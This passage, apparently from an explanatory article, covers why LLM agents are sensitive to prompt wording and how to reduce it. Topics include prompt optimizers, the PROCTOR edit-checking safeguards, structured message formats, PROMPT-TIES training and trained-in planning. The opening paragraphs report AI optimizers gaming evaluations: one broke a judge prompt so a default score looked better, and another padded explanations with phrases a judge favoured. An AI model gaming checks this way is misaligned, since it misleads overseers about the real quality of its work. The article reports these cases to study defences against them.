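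In another case, an optimizer replaced a code judge's entire scoring instructions with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained ratings that the parser could read, so the software silently recorded 3 out of 5 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the broken prompt. A constant rating can have a lower average error than a judge's actual ratings. For example, if experts rate four programs 2, 3, 3 and 4, a lenient judge that rates them 4, 4, 5 and 4 has an average error of 1.25, while a constant rating of 3 has an average error of 0.5.

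A third optimizer found that a judge favored explanations containing certain stock phrases, and instructed the agent to include them in every explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent did not get better at finding faults in contracts.

Wahi's response is a system called PROCTOR. One model diagnoses failures and a second proposes a small edit to the prompt. Ordinary code then checks that the edit is within size limits, doesn't direct the agent to read files or run commands, and leaves the prompt readable with the same declared output format. A third model reviews the edit but can't overrule a failed check. None of the three models can apply the edit. If it passes both the checks and the review, the coordinating agent applies it, reruns the tests, and restores the old prompt if the pass rate falls.

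Wahi reports 13 rejected or reversed changes over about 50 rounds of optimization. Six of these had passed both the code checks and the model's review, and one of the six lowered a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%, so reading an edit is evidently a poor substitute for running the agent with it.

The count of 13 overstates how well the safeguards worked, however. It includes the broken judge prompt, which Wahi says elsewhere only a human audit caught. Another two rejections came from a mismatch within the system itself, because the optimizer's instructions allowed up to three examples per edit while the code allowed one.

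PROCTOR might also fail to stop an optimizer from deleting the tax rules. The code doesn't check the labels, and when the label is wrong, deleting the rules raises the pass rate, so the final test would favor the deletion. The reviewing model might flag it, but that model isn't told that the label is wrong either. A shop could require a person to approve every deletion of a policy rule and to inspect the cases that prompted it.

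The checks use far fewer tokens than running the agent. In one optimization run on 100 cases, the three models used about 15,000 tokens, while the tests used about 45 million. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points, or two cases, on the 19 held-out cases. Wahi's paper is a field report without a controlled comparison, so it can't show how much each safeguard contributes, and it doesn't measure sensitivity to rewording.

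### Fixed formats and checks between components

Checks can also run every time the agent does. The refund agent's planner could return a list of steps chosen from a fixed set of names. Code would reject any plan that issues a refund before verifying the customer and the delivery date, then prompt the planner for a new one. This would catch the two-step plan that omitted the checks, but not the mix-up with last year's kettle, because comparing that kettle's delivery date with the 30-day rule would confirm the mistaken refusal.

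A fixed format can prevent most formatting errors, as Meta-Ctrl's did, but it doesn't necessarily make the outcome less sensitive to wording. In the closest trial of this, Bai and Shi had agents exchange free text, text with labeled fields, or JSON in which some fields accept only certain values. The table gives average scores on HotpotQA and the coding test LiveCodeBench.

| Message format | Original prompts | After GEPA | After MIPRO |
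|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 21.1 | 22.8 | 21.3 |
| Labeled fields | 18.6 | 21.0 | 23.4 |
| JSON | 17.9 | 22.1 | 24.1 |

Bai and Shi emphasize that prompt optimization helped more when messages had a fixed structure. But the structured teams started about three points lower than the free-text teams. They were slightly behind after GEPA and finished ahead only with MIPRO. The trial doesn't measure sensitivity, because nobody reworded the prompts under each format. If anything, a larger gain from new prompts suggests that the structured teams' results depended more on what their prompts said.

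A fixed format also creates a new way for the system to fail. One of Wahi's optimizers changed an agent's output from a single JSON object to a list. The findings were correct, but the scoring program expected an object and crashed, which could reduce a working agent's score to zero. A crash is easier to notice than a default rating of 3, so a component that receives unreadable text should report an error instead of filling in a value.

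### Training a model on many wordings

The remedies above leave the model unchanged. Sadrieh tried to make the model itself less sensitive by training it on several wordings of each question. Each wording produces a gradient, which indicates how much to raise or lower each of the model's weights. These gradients often conflict. In Llama 3.2 1B, the gradients from at least two wordings had opposite signs for 57% of the weights, and averaging the gradients reduced their size by about a fifth.

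Sadrieh's method, PROMPT-TIES, resolves the conflicts by first setting the smallest 20% of each wording's gradient values to zero. For each weight, it then picks the direction with the larger total and averages only the values that point that way. If three wordings give a weight values of +0.6, +0.4 and −0.4, the ordinary average is +0.2, but PROMPT-TIES gives +0.5. A variant called PROMPT-DARE, which drops values at random in the first step, produced similar results.

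Sadrieh trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others. Answers are scored out of 100 by their overlap with the reference answer. The main measure is how much a question's score varies across wordings, averaged over the questions that the model answered well under at least one wording. The table compares PROMPT-TIES with ordinary training on the same wordings in random order.

| Model | Variance: ordinary → PROMPT-TIES | Average score | Score under the worst wording |
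|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.124 → 0.056 | 54.8 → 54.1 | 44.1 → 44.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.114 → 0.067 | 52.2 → 50.0 | 30.9 → 30.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.031 → 0.026 | 65.8 → 64.3 | 52.3 → 53.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.033 → 0.034 | 59.9 → 55.0 | 43.4 → 36.7 |

This is a real drop in sensitivity for the two small models. If every answer were either right or wrong, a variance of 0.124 would mean that two randomly chosen wordings disagree on about 25% of these questions, and 0.056 would mean about 11%. But the worst wording for each dataset was about as bad as before.

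The larger models gained little, and Qwen3 8B lost almost five points of its average score. Sadrieh blames LoRA, a form of training that saves computation by adjusting only a small set of added weights, because the method may not combine LoRA updates properly. But Sadrieh used LoRA for the two larger models and not for the two small ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of LoRA from that of size. The larger models also had less room to improve, since their variance was already below the best result for the small ones.

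A model can become more consistent by repeating the same wrong answer. Sadrieh examined six questions on which the ordinary Llama 3.2 1B had given mixed answers. After PROMPT-TIES, the model gave the same answer under every wording for four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong. The variance measure doesn't penalize this, because it leaves out questions that the model never answers correctly.

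None of these tests involved an agent. The models mostly classified text or gave short answers, and the wordings contained no typing errors. Sadrieh cites Aissi and colleagues, who used a related training method in their work on agents that overfit to their prompts during reinforcement learning. Robustness may be difficult to carry over to new tasks. Penalizing the Llama models for answering differently under different wordings made them more consistent on the kinds of task they had trained on, but the advantage disappeared on new ones.

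Companies that rent access to a commercial model cannot train it to be less sensitive. Letting the model reason before it answers requires no training, but in Brittlebench it only slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's performance losses from prompt changes.

### Training planning and memory into the model

A more radical remedy is to eliminate the separate components. Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pipelines*, describe a shift from agents that external code and prompts hold together to agents whose model has learned to plan, use tools and manage memory. In their notation, the first kind chooses an action a by

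a = f(π)

where π is the model's own way of choosing and f is the surrounding pipeline. In the second kind, the agent's way of choosing is simply π. The model learns it through reinforcement learning, by attempting tasks and receiving a reward for good outcomes, so nobody has to write out model plans. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 learned to plan in this way, and OpenAI's o3 learned when to call tools.

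Sang and colleagues call pipelines "rigid and brittle", meaning that a fixed procedure adapts poorly to unforeseen circumstances. This problem is different from sensitivity to wording, and fixing one won't necessarily fix the other.

If the refund agent's model did its own planning, there would be no planner prompt to reword and no parser to misread the plan. But the model would still choose its actions based on text, including the shop's rules, the tool descriptions, Dana's message and the March note. At least part of the sensitivity to wording would move into this one prompt, which would affect every decision.

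The evidence suggests that trained-in abilities reduce prompt sensitivity but don't eliminate it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that models were more sensitive with tools, and the models' built-in format for tool calls removed only part of that increase. Upsun found that newer models can work with much shorter prompts, which leaves less text to get wrong. But GPT-5.5 and the newest Gemini agents lost accuracy when Rabanser and colleagues reworded the questions in the GAIA benchmark.

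Training could even create a dependence on particular wordings. In Sadrieh's experiments, models trained on more wordings generally scored higher and varied less. An agent that learned to plan with one scaffold and one set of prompts might therefore do worse when a developer changes the prompts.

The format of an agent's memory involves a further trade-off. In one approach that Sang and colleagues describe, the agent learns to store and retrieve text as it would use any other tool, so the notes still end up in its prompt. In another, MemoryLLM, the model stores its memories as numbers that it updates internally. Because this memory contains no sentences, nobody can reword it, but developers also can't read and correct it. If the agent wrongly remembered that Dana's kettle was too old for a refund, the shop couldn't fix the mistake by editing a note.
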